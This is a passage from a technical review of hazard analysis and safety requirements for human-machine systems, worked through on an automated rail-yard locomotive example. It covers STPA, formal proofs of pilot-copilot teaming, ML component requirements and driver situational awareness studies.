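In STPA, analysts must list an unsafe action even if a safeguard might prevent the accident. They cannot leave out "the detector does not command braking" just because an operator is watching. This makes STPA a useful check on safety claims that rely on human action, because the analyst has to list the unsafe actions of both the machine and the operator before claiming that one will make up for the other.

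The next step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. A controller may break down, follow a poor rule, receive a bad command from another controller or rely on an incorrect model of the system. In some scenarios, the system carries out a correct command badly. On one military aircraft, a maintenance worker engaged a mechanical lock to hold the bomb bay door open while working in its path. People in the cockpit then commanded the door to close. The lock blocked the command but did not cancel it, and when the worker released the lock several hours later, the door closed and killed them.

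Finally, the analyst turns the unsafe actions and scenarios into constraints. Reversing the first row of the table gives "the operator must brake when a person is on the track ahead and the locomotive is not braking". This constraint is correct but not very useful, because an operator who believes the track is empty will not know that it applies. A more useful constraint must address the reason for that belief.

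### What the operator believes

The basic method gives little guidance on why people form false beliefs. Researchers at General Motors and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on an extension that examines these beliefs in more detail. In *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016) divide a person's beliefs into three groups: the current state of the process, how the process behaves, and the environment. They also separate how a person updates these beliefs from how they choose an action. The handbook has a similar model, with a fourth group for beliefs about other controllers. Leveson and Thomas treat a loss of situational awareness as a mismatch between such beliefs and reality. A separate section below covers the theory of situational awareness.

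In the yard accident, the unsafe action is that the operator does not brake when a person is on the track ahead. The analyst should not replace that condition with "when the display shows a clear track", because the handbook requires an unsafe action to describe the true situation and the scenario to include whatever misled the controller. The operator might believe the following.

| Belief about | What the operator believes | What is true | Where the belief came from |
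|---|---|---|---|
| The state of the track | Nobody is there | A worker is kneeling in the glare | The picture and the banner |
| The machine's behaviour | A green banner means the track is safe | It means only that the detector found nobody | Months in which green was always right |
| The environment | Nobody works on this track in the morning | A repair began at seven o'clock | The manager did not tell the operator |

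For someone with these beliefs, it makes sense not to brake, and telling the operator to be more careful would change none of them. The analyst can instead write one constraint for the machine and one for the operation:

- The display shall mark a stretch of track as unchecked at least 60 metres before the locomotive reaches it if glare, darkness or dirt could hide a person there, and shall never show a track as clear merely because the detector has found nobody.
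- The operator shall stop the locomotive before an unchecked stretch, and shall move it on only after someone beside the track has confirmed by radio that the stretch is empty.

A mark at 60 metres gives the operator nearly 14 seconds to react instead of about one, after allowing for the stopping distance of 22 metres. A stronger design would stop the locomotive automatically and leave the operator only the decision to move on.

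These constraints do not cover every miss. The detector may miss a worker in a dark cape even in good light, when the display would not mark the track as unchecked. The constraints also create a new command, the permission to move on, which needs its own row in the table. If the display marks the track as unchecked every sunny morning, people may start to give that permission without looking. Neither constraint has a failure rate yet, because STPA does not produce probabilities. The analyst still has to decide how often the display can be allowed to fail to mark a bad stretch, and how to turn that limit into a measurable target for the software.

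*Engineering for humans*, France's 2017 master's thesis, applied the extension to four versions of an automated parking system with different levels of automation. This let France compare how each design would affect the driver's behaviour, which is useful when engineers have not yet chosen one. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, used the extension to examine how the pilots of Air France flight 447 controlled the aircraft's pitch during the stall. They already knew how that flight ended, so the exercise is weaker evidence that analysts could have predicted the pilots' actions.

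### How much STPA finds, and what it costs

According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison so far STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, and took less time and money. They developed and teach the method, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. A longer list of scenarios is also only an indirect sign of safety, since some may never happen.

According to the handbook, its list of four ways a command can be unsafe is provably complete, but the proof does not cover the situations and causes that an analyst has to think of within each one. For example, an analyst who has never been in a rail yard at sunrise may leave out the glare. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal way to write loss scenarios, to help beginners who get stuck and to make gaps easier for reviewers to spot.

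STPA can also produce too many results. In *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025) report that it can produce up to a few thousand requirements for something as complex as helicopter operations. They worked with the UK Civil Aviation Authority on electric aircraft that take off vertically, and ranked the requirements by combining the priority of the unsafe action with a score for the proposed measure. The type of measure makes up 40 per cent of that score. Removing the cause through a different design scores highest, and training and procedures score lowest. Another 30 per cent depends on whether existing regulations already cover the requirement, and low cost and quick implementation count for 15 per cent each.

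Under this scheme, the yard's display constraint would score higher than the radio procedure on type but might score worse on cost and time. Chen and colleagues randomly vary the experts' scores over many simulated rankings to see which positions are stable. This shows how much the order depends on small differences of opinion, but if all the experts underrate the same hazard, the ranking will be wrong even though it is stable.

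### Other ways to search

The predictive error analysis that GAMA published in response to the 737 MAX accidents starts with the crew's tasks instead of the system's commands. Specialists in human factors, flying, system design and safety break each task into steps. They check each step against a list of error types, such as failing to act, acting too late, turning a control the wrong way or misreading a display. They rate the severity of each error first without the design's protections and then with them. GAMA recommends accepting an error in normal conditions only if its remaining effect is "major" or less. A cover over a switch makes an error less likely but does not lower its severity rating, because pressing the wrong switch has the same consequences with or without a cover.

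This analysis can identify errors that are too rare to show up in a simulator test. It would also quickly find that the yard operator might fail to brake and that the display would not reveal the mistake. But GAMA does not count following a wrong or incomplete procedure as a crew error, and the analysts pass the procedure to another expert. The yard operator did follow the instructions, so both the analysts and the other expert could miss the problem. GAMA also recommends assessing one error at a time. Analysts who do this may miss an accident that results from two errors, such as a manager forgetting to report a repair and an operator relying on the banner.

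Hazard trees give analysts a starting point. *Hazard analysis for human-on-the-loop interactions in sUAS systems* describes a set for small drones that fly themselves while people supervise. The researchers began with known system hazards and worked out where people interact with the drones, what could go wrong at each of those points, and how to reduce the risk. They compared the trees with recent drone incidents and asked six experts to use them on planned missions. The trees covered a wide variety of missions and helped the experts think of hazards. The trial was small, however, and a ready-made tree is most useful for problems its builders already knew about, so the yard would need its own trees.

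The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed, is a way to study how people keep a system safe on ordinary days. The analyst describes each activity by its input, output, the conditions and resources it needs, what controls it, and its timing. The analyst then examines how the activities vary in practice and how several small variations could combine into a large one.

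In the yard, a FRAM analyst might learn that track workers always radio the operator before they kneel at a coupling, although no procedure requires it. This habit may prevent more accidents than the banner does. If the owner gives the operator six locomotives to supervise, the operator may be too busy to answer, and the workers may stop calling. An STPA analyst who drew the control structure from official documents would not know about the calls. However, FRAM requires the analyst to observe or interview people at work, which is difficult when the system does not exist yet. It also does not produce a failure rate.

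### A formal check of pilot and copilot

Once engineers have written requirements for a human-machine team, they can use mathematical proof to check whether the requirements are consistent and whether the software meets them. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) did this for urban air mobility (short passenger flights over cities) in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*. Their aircraft had a human pilot and a software copilot that followed written rules and did not learn from data.

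The teaming requirements came from Crew Resource Management, the training in which airline crews learn to share information and decisions. It teaches that a crew member who passes on information should wait for an acknowledgement, and that the pilot in command listens to the others but makes the final decision. The copilot therefore had to tell the pilot when a sensor became unreliable and let the pilot agree or disagree before it switched to another.

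The researchers studied two situations. In one, tall buildings disturbed the satellite positioning signal, and the copilot detected that the satellite-based position no longer matched those from two other sensors. In the other, the pilot saw a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and broke off the landing, and the copilot proposed other sites.

Their model included the pilot and the copilot as components, each with a list of guaranteed behaviours. The pilot, for example, was guaranteed to answer every message about an unreliable sensor. The researchers acknowledged that nobody can impose requirements on a person in this way. They used a software tool to prove nine properties of the team from these guarantees. One was that the aircraft would keep using the same sensor if the pilot disagreed with the copilot's warning.

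The researchers then had to show that the copilot's actual rules worked as modeled. They automatically translated the rules for a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible states for violations, and ran 24 queries on the sensor problem and 26 on the broken-off landing.

The proofs and simulations exposed nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the pilot's assumed behaviour. Three of the design errors directly affected teamwork. The copilot overlooked the pilot's answer about a sensor, overlooked the pilot's choice of a new landing site, and recommended switching to another sensor without checking that it was reliable. A list of component faults would have included none of these three, because the software was following its rules.

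A translation error produced misleading proofs. The translator had given some variables the wrong type, so the checker confirmed properties that should have failed. The researchers became suspicious because the proofs finished immediately. The two sets of proofs also did not match exactly, because the model contained a "recommended sensor" and the copilot's rules did not.

### If the operator does not answer

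The proofs about the team apply to a pilot who answers every warning at the model's next time step, but a busy pilot may not answer that quickly. Under the copilot's requirements, the aircraft changes sensors only if the pilot agrees, so if the pilot says nothing, the aircraft keeps navigating by a sensor that the copilot has found unreliable.

This contradicts one of the nine properties. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had proved that an unreliable sensor could stay in use only if the pilot had disagreed, the sensor had only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor had been available a moment earlier. If the pilot doesn't answer, the sensor can stay in use even when none of these conditions holds. They left late and missing answers, and copilots that learn, to future work.

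The gap can be expressed as a probability. Let *A* mean that the pilot behaves as assumed and *G* that the team has the desired property. The proof shows that *G* is true whenever *A* is true. So, if the model is otherwise correct:

P(not *G*) ≤ P(not *A*).

If pilots fail to answer one warning in 20, the proof guarantees the property for only 19 warnings in 20. Some of the remaining cases may turn out well, but the proof doesn't cover them. It also doesn't support the figure of one in 20, which has to come from observing pilots.

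The proof is still useful because it makes a vague reliance on the pilot precise enough for engineers to test in a simulator. The interface can also enforce some assumptions. For example, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest greying out the button for breaking off a landing when the aircraft is not landing. But this only works for actions the pilot should not take, so it cannot ensure that a distracted pilot answers a warning.

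Engineers can sometimes remove the assumption instead. The copilot could switch to a reliable sensor after ten seconds without an answer and tell the pilot. The pilot would lose some authority, and a wrong diagnosis by the copilot could take effect unchecked. The choice is easier for the yard locomotive, which, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stand still until the operator confirms that the track is empty. An STPA analyst would find the case of the silent pilot early, because "nobody gives the command" is the first row of the table, and could then ask for a proof that covers silence as well as agreement and disagreement.

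### Language models as assistants

Safety engineers have begun to use language models to draft hazard analyses. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites several tests of how well the models do this. In one, 64 per cent of the models' responses contained useful information. In another, four models drafted hazard and operability studies, which are used in the process industries, and only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. ChatGPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models probably make fewer such mistakes.

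Siddique is more concerned about the hazards a draft leaves out, and describes four ways a draft can narrow an engineer's thinking. The draft sets the categories, so hazards outside them are harder to imagine. Engineers spend most of their effort, which Siddique estimates at 60 to 70 per cent, checking what is on the page, and have little left for finding what is missing. They doubt their own findings if the model did not report them. Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule.

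In Siddique's theory these effects multiply. If three of them each removed a fifth of an engineer's remaining ability to find hazards, about half would be left (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). That is a loss of 49 per cent, whereas adding the three losses would give 60 per cent. Siddique nevertheless concludes that the total loss is far greater than addition would suggest. This conclusion must depend on something else, such as Siddique's further assumption that time pressure makes the other three effects worse.

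The practical advice does not depend on the exact figures. Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work:

- The model writes a draft and the engineer reviews it. All four effects apply.
- The engineers and the model work separately, and a lead analyst combines the results. Only the time pressure remains, and it is usually milder.
- The engineers do all the safety reasoning, and the model handles formatting and cross-references. None of the effects reaches the core analysis, as long as the two kinds of work stay separate.
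- The engineer completes an analysis first and then asks the model for gaps. The engineer is free to explore, but may still doubt findings that the model does not share, and may still be short of time.

Some evidence for this concern comes from outside safety engineering. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, cited by Siddique, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Fewer tasks are beyond stronger models, but an engineer reading a polished draft may not be able to tell which ones are. Siddique therefore argues that companies should qualify the whole way of working, whereas the AI annex in the draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 covers qualifying the tool.

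For the yard, the analyst would draw the control structure and fill in the table of unsafe actions before asking a language model what was missing. The yard's owner could test this advice by giving a second analyst a draft written by the model to review, then comparing the hazards that only one of the analysts found.

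## Safety requirements for the machine-learning component

A hazard analysis produces constraints, such as "the locomotive must not keep moving towards a person on the track". The team that trains the detector cannot test a model against this constraint, because it can only measure the outputs the model produces from images. Someone has to translate the constraint into numerical requirements for the model, and then show that a model that meets them would make the locomotive safe enough.

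### From the system to the model

Researchers at the University of York have published two linked methods for this work. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system, and *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes its eight stages. Engineers define the operating domain, look for hazardous scenarios in it and write a safe operating concept, which outlines how the system stays safe in normal use, difficult conditions and after failures. They then derive the system's safety requirements and divide them among the parts of the design. The last three stages cover hazardous failures, operation outside the intended domain, and verification. In the yard, engineers using SACE would assign the detector its share of the limit of one failed stop in 5,000 encounters.

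The second method, AMLAS, begins when an ML component receives such a requirement. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, ML safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The requirement entering the first stage does not mention machine learning and would apply to any technology. It should already account for backup systems and for any person who oversees the component, including that person's automation bias. The developers then translate it into requirements for the model. The guidance gives the example of a car that has to detect pedestrians at a crossing.

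| Step | Requirement in the pedestrian example |
|---|---|
| Component | When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component identifies pedestrians on or close to it, in their correct positions |
| Model | Each box the model draws around a pedestrian is at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole person |
| Performance | The model places a given feature within 5 pixels of its true position in each frame, and identifies people in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
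| Robustness | The model does this in the full range of lighting the car will meet, and whatever the person's pose |
| Data | Labellers record each pedestrian's position as the point of the body closest to the road |

Performance requirements set a score the model must reach. Robustness requirements set the range of conditions in which it must keep reaching that score, including conditions that differ somewhat from the training data, such as a flooded road or a failing sensor.

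Each step makes the requirement easier to test but harder to connect with the crossing. Five pixels, for example, cover twice as much ground at 50 metres as at 25. The accuracy figure is worse, because a useless model can meet it. If a person is in the defined area in one frame out of 20, a model that never reports anyone is right in 95 per cent of frames, above the required 0.93. The developers need a minimum for recall, the share of the people present that the model finds, and a separate limit on false detections. Hawkins and colleagues themselves warn against relying on a single measure, and point out that some errors matter more than others. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70.

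AMLAS therefore calls for evidence that the translated requirements keep the meaning of the original. Experts can review them, or engineers can simulate how a car whose component meets them behaves at the crossing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory, say that anyone who replaces "the component is safe" with "the component meets these requirements" must separately argue that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid.

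In a worked example in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues require a detector to find a stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, to report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They then combine these limits into one requirement for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score measures how well a model finds objects, avoids false detections and draws accurate boxes around objects. Because accurate boxes can offset missed signs in the score, the developers still have to show that every model scoring 0.90 meets all three original limits.

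### Requirements for the data

Since the data stand in for a written specification, they need requirements too. AMLAS groups these under four properties:

- Relevance: the data match the intended operating domain. The yard needs pictures taken from the height of a locomotive's cameras, because pictures from a drone would show people from the wrong angle.
- Completeness: the data cover the conditions in the robustness requirements. For the yard these would include low sun, floodlights, rain and workers who kneel or crouch.
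- Accuracy: the labels are right. Hawkins and colleagues cite an eye-disease model that made 30 per cent fewer errors after specialists settled disputed labels together instead of by majority vote.
- Balance: no important group is scarce. In data behind a well-known model for predicting kidney injury, 93.6 per cent of patients were male, although doctors would use the model for women as well.

The number of combinations a complete dataset must cover grows quickly. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage. That makes 1,728 combinations, and their example requires samples of every viable one. The developers in the example find too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones.

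Recommendations also differ somewhat on how to balance the data. The stop-sign example requires equal numbers of samples of each road sign. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) instead proposes giving more weight to riskier inputs, so that the model makes fewer errors on them. The second approach suits the yard better. Workers rarely kneel on the track in the dark, but failing to detect one who does is far more dangerous than failing to detect someone walking past at noon.

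### From encounters to images

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows where a figure such as 0.93 can come from by deriving one for a system that alerts pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Pai gives the detector a failure probability, as engineers normally do only for hardware, and allows it to miss a sign in at most one taxi operation in 5,000. The yard locomotive happens to have the same limit.

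The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres a second and can slow by 6 metres per second squared. Pilots take 3 seconds to react, and the detector has to work from 85 metres away. The reaction uses up 46 metres and the braking another 20, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The detector analyses 12 images in its detection window and confirms the sign if it finds it in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign if it fails on seven or more. If it fails on each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

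P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed from *i* = 7 to *i* = 12.

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result is below 1 in 5,000 if *p* is below about 0.124. Pai rounds this down and requires that the model miss the sign in at most one image in ten, which brings the chance of missing the sign altogether to about 1 in 20,000.

The same calculation works for the yard. The locomotive needs 22 of its 25 metres to stop, so the detector has 3 metres, or just over a second, to find a person. If it analyses 12 images in that time and applies the same rule, it too can be allowed to miss the person in one image in ten. That miss rate would use a quarter of the allowance of 1 in 5,000 and leave the rest for faults in the brakes and elsewhere.

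Crediting the operator does little to relax the detector's per-image requirement here. If the operator catches nine in ten of the detector's misses, the allowable miss rate per encounter rises tenfold, but the allowable miss rate per image rises only from about 12 to 18 per cent. On these assumptions, a slightly better model would improve safety as much as a very attentive operator.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Pai defends it for the aircraft system, but in the yard it would often be wrong, since a worker hidden by glare in one image is probably still hidden in the next. Suppose that in one encounter in 100 the sun hides the worker in every image, and that in all other encounters the detector misses the worker in only one image in 100. The average miss rate is then about 2 per cent, well within the limit of 10 per cent, but the locomotive fails to stop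 in at least one encounter in 100, which is 50 times the allowed rate.

The developers can guard against this by setting the limit for whole encounters and setting it separately for each condition, so that good results in clear weather cannot offset bad results in glare. This is a stronger reason for robustness requirements than the general wish for a model to cope with variety.

### Judgements that have to be made in advance

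Engineers have often been able to leave a threshold vague because a qualified person would interpret it. For example, a driver's manual can say "keep a safe distance", and a hospital guideline can say "adjust the dose gradually". Society accepts this because the driver or doctor is accountable for how they interpret the instruction. Hawkins and colleagues point out that when an ML component takes over the task, developers and experts in the field will probably have to interpret such thresholds at the design stage.

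McDermid and colleagues cite a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which Jia and others built a safety requirement into a model's training by changing the measure of error that training minimizes. The requirement was a limit on abrupt changes in drug dose. A doctor can judge whether a change is too abrupt for a particular patient, but for a model that recommends doses, the limit must be specified as a number. In another sepsis study, Festor and others applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that supports doctors' treatment decisions.

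A fixed limit that protects most patients could delay the right treatment for a few who need a sudden change. A doctor who makes the final decision can go beyond the recommendation, but may not realise that the model's advice is cautious because of a limit and not because of anything about the patient. The design team should therefore record who chose the limit and why, and tell the doctor when it has affected a recommendation.

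A train driver in the yard might follow the rule "if in doubt, stop". The detector gives each possible person a score between 0 and 1, so someone has to decide how high a score must be to count as doubt. A low threshold makes the locomotive stop for shadows, but with a high one it may not stop for a kneeling worker. The developers choose the threshold months before anyone is on the track, and they will not be present when the detector is used.

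### Keeping track of the reasons

For such decisions to be open to challenge, an engineer must be able to trace each requirement back to a hazard and forward to a test result. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed the field in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and found that this traceability was the main thing missing, with few concrete ways to achieve it. One proposal links six kinds of model in a matrix but does not explain why the linked elements belong together. Another replaces detailed software requirements with training data, network designs and training settings, but gives too little detail to judge whether it works. Retraining makes the problem worse, because the model changes while the requirements stay the same.

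The survey also found no agreed definition of robustness, and no simple relation between a model's recall and its safety. In one experiment it cites, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label only 81 per cent of the time. According to the survey, York's SACE and AMLAS methods set out what developers should demonstrate, but give little detail on how to write good ML safety requirements or how to judge them. This criticism comes partly from Hawkins, who helped to write AMLAS.

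Shahbeigi and Hawkins suggest attaching a "satisfaction argument" to each link between a higher and a lower requirement, to show why meeting the lower one is enough to meet the higher one. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), by Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, applies this to a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres a second in a lane 3.7 metres wide. The table shows the main steps.

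| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per hour |
| Perception | Do not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 in a billion per hour |
| Perception | Do not rely on earlier lane markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
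| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |
| Model | Mean squared error in the position of detected lanes below 0.66 metres |

Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct. It matters because a strip of old paint wrongly detected as a lane marking can pull the car sideways, just as a missed marking can. The limit on consecutive frames matters because a single bad image will not cause a crash, but bad images lasting a second and a half may.

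The final figures are less secure than their derivation suggests. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist from frame to frame, and calculate that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7 per cent of frames, an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then lower the minimum to 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors, citing validation results and other safeguards in the car.

The calculation is hard to follow. It multiplies an initial failure rate by a growth factor of 1.05 and requires the result after 143 frames to stay below 6 in 10 billion. A rate that starts at 2.7 per cent and grows cannot be below that limit. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivation to later work, which may resolve this inconsistency.

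The position requirement uses the wrong unit. It limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, but mean squared error is measured in square metres. If the developers read the limit as 0.66 square metres, the typical error could reach 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception requirement allows.

Still, these gaps are visible only because the case study sets out each link. A requirement that stated only an accuracy of 0.889 would look reasonable, but a reviewer would have nothing to check it against.

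The case study also offers a more useful way to write requirements, in which each one specifies its context, condition, measure, threshold, number of inputs, permitted failure probability and confidence. For the yard, such a requirement might read: "By day and under floodlights, when a person is on the track 22 to 25 metres ahead, the detector shall find the person in at least six of 12 consecutive images, except in at most one encounter in 20,000, with 95 per cent confidence." The developers then write a version for each part of the operating domain, such as rain or low sun, until they have covered the whole domain. Shahbeigi and colleagues also identify which conditions matter. Road surface affects lane detection but air temperature probably does not, so leaving out temperature removes many combinations of conditions. They have not yet derived requirements for the data.

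Software may help track the links between requirements and tests. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) found that none of the work it cites defines a machine-checkable chain from requirement to measure to test result. It proposes a format that defines such a chain and rejects circular links. A program can then detect a missing link, but an engineer still has to judge whether the reason for each link is sound. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) starts instead from failures that developers observe. It treats each failure as an obstacle to one of the system's goals and revises the data, model, system and requirements together, so that a fix in one does not contradict another unnoticed.

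### Whether anyone can specify a pedestrian

All these methods face the fundamental objection that a requirement to detect pedestrians has no exact meaning if nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it, and found that about half no longer apply without a specification, even if engineers can interpret the model.

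One approach is to specify as much as possible. For a component that detects pedestrians, a sufficient condition identifies things that are almost certainly pedestrians, such as an upright figure with a head, torso, two arms and two legs. A necessary condition rules out things that are almost certainly not pedestrians, such as an object more than eight feet tall. An invariant specifies a change that should not affect the result, such as moving the person to another part of the picture. Developers can use these rules to choose a type of model, guide its training, test it, and check its outputs in use.

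This partial specification relies on terms such as "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki suggest replacing the words with a jointed wire figure that a program can fit to the image. The rules are still weakest in difficult cases. A worker kneeling half behind a buffer doesn't match the upright figure, and being less than eight feet tall doesn't show that an object is a person.

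Sometimes engineers can avoid the concept altogether. Salay and Czarnecki note that a car can avoid hitting pedestrians without identifying them as pedestrians if it avoids all objects, and "object" is much easier to specify. The yard locomotive could likewise stop for anything solid on the track. It would then need an exception for wagons, because it has to drive up to them and couple to them. That exception would have to exclude a worker standing in front of a wagon, so the specification problem would return, but in a much smaller part of the yard's operation.

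Safety requirements for a vision model can also be based on human performance. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, showed about 2,000 people pictures with and without cars for a fifth of a second each. They altered the pictures in eight ways, including blur, frost and changes in brightness, and measured how much of each change people could tolerate before they recognised cars less well. Within that range, they required a model to do no worse on the altered pictures than on the originals. This test requires labelled pictures but no other definition of a car.

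None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, although several came close to meeting one of them. The models had not trained on such a wide range of changes and are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The method also has limits that newer models would not remove. It compares a model's performance on changed pictures with its own performance on clear ones, so a detector that misses half the workers in both would pass. People tolerated much more frost in one image set than in the other, so the thresholds apply only to the kind of pictures people saw. The requirement also does not cover changes that defeat human vision, so a detector may miss a worker hidden by glare and still comply if people could not see the worker either.

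The remaining option is to monitor the model in use. A separate program can check its outputs against the partial specification, and when the model's confidence is low, the system can fall back on a cautious rule, such as treating anything under eight feet tall as a pedestrian. Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider such monitoring essential to make up for what a partial specification leaves out. But a monitor can only check the model's outputs, so it can't catch the error if the detector never reports the worker in the glare. If the detector finds someone and then loses them, a rule that people do not vanish would help, and the locomotive could keep braking until the operator confirms that the track is clear.

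The objection therefore rules out a complete specification, and so any claim that a model is correct for all inputs. Engineers can still limit how often a model misses people in named conditions, as long as they agree on labels for the test pictures. It remains uncertain whether the pictures and conditions they chose resemble the yard.

### What the operator needs from the component

A detector could meet every requirement so far and still work poorly with the person supervising it. The AMLAS pedestrian example sets limits on position, accuracy, lighting and pose, but none that concern an operator. McDermid and colleagues suggest that systems with shared human and machine control may be riskier than more automated ones, because supervising a machine and taking over from it are both difficult. The list therefore needs at least four more attributes.

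The first is timing. In Pai's example, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, which determines how long the detector has. If pilots needed 4 seconds, only 0.2 seconds would remain, enough for about two images, which is too few for the rule of six in 12 to work. The warning an operator needs therefore sets a time limit for the model. Developers can easily overlook this limit because they cannot test it on the model alone. AMLAS leaves such real-time targets to tests of the complete component on its actual hardware.

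If the component shows a confidence figure, a requirement should cover how accurate that figure is. When the detector reports a person with 80 per cent confidence, a person should be there about 80 per cent of the time, in rain and at night as well as on average. Salay and Czarnecki warn that a common way of estimating confidence becomes less reliable for rarer inputs, where an operator most needs it. A display that shows 99 per cent confidence for an empty track in low sun would do more harm than one that shows no confidence figure.

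False alarms need a limit even when each one is harmless, because an operator who has released the brake after fifty needless stops in the yard may release it just as quickly when the danger is real. Pai separates false alarms from missed alerts but derives requirements only for missed alerts. The stop-sign example limits false detections to 1 per cent of frames, which at 30 frames a second would still allow 18 a minute if the car reacted to every frame. Requiring several detections before an alarm reduces false alarms but makes the component more likely to miss someone. The right limit depends partly on how rare real dangers are.

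Finally, the component should warn the operator before conditions leave its operating domain. According to McDermid and colleagues, assuming that a system always stays inside its domain is unrealistic, and handing control back to a person when it leaves may be impracticable or unethical. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report that carmakers now need functions that detect when a car enters or leaves its domain. For the yard, the requirement could be that the locomotive shall alert the operator when fog, darkness or dirt shortens the distance at which the detector meets its miss limit, and shall slow down until it can stop within that distance. At 5 km/h it needs about 6 metres to stop instead of 22, so it could keep moving in fog that hides everything more than 10 metres away while the operator decides whether it should continue.

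## Situational awareness as a source of requirements

A warning that fog has shortened the detector's range protects a track worker only if the operator understands what it means and what is likely to happen next. In other words, the operator needs situational awareness. The most widely used definition comes from the researcher Mica Endsley, whose model has three levels. Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, describe it as one of the most cited ideas in ergonomics. In the yard, the levels might look like this:

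- Perception (level 1) is noticing the things that matter and their current state. The operator sees a figure in a dark cape beside a wagon 50 metres ahead.
- Comprehension (level 2) is understanding what they mean for the task. The figure is a worker who is about to uncouple the wagon and will step between the rails.
- Projection (level 3) is anticipating what comes next. The locomotive will reach the worker in 18 seconds unless somebody or something stops it.

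In Endsley's model, decisions and actions come after the levels of situational awareness, so an operator can be fully aware of a danger and still press the wrong button.

Attention is where a person directs their eyes and thoughts. An operator can't become aware of anything without it, but can stare at a worker and still draw the wrong conclusion. Workload is the share of a person's capacity that a task takes up. It can be low even when awareness is poor, for example after two hours of watching an empty track. Mode awareness is the part of situational awareness that concerns the machine's current settings. If the yard locomotive has a coupling mode in which it doesn't stop for wagons, the operator has to know when that mode is on.

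Engineers sometimes also use "situational awareness" for a machine's own model of its surroundings, such as the detector's list of people and their positions. That list can be right while the operator is mistaken, or the reverse, so a requirement has to specify whether it covers the machine's model or the operator's understanding.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

An experiment on a Swedish test track shows that drivers can look at something without understanding it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three trials in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses video of 76 of these drivers to time their reactions.

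Each of the 76 drivers sat behind the wheel for 30 minutes while the car followed another at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. Sixteen drivers had read instructions, and 60 had received classroom training. The researchers told all the drivers to supervise continuously and intervene when necessary, for example if there was an object in the lane, which the automation could not handle. Drivers who looked away too long or too often got a reminder on the instrument panel. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

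At the end of the drive, the automated car came over a crest and the driver could see an object in the lane, 206 metres and about 11 seconds ahead. It was either a garbage bag or an inflatable dummy of a stationary car. The car in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane when the object was about 60 metres and three seconds away. The automated car did not brake or give a warning.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object. The crash rate was 30 per cent among those who had to keep their hands on the wheel and 26 per cent among the others. All but one driver kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered and none braked.

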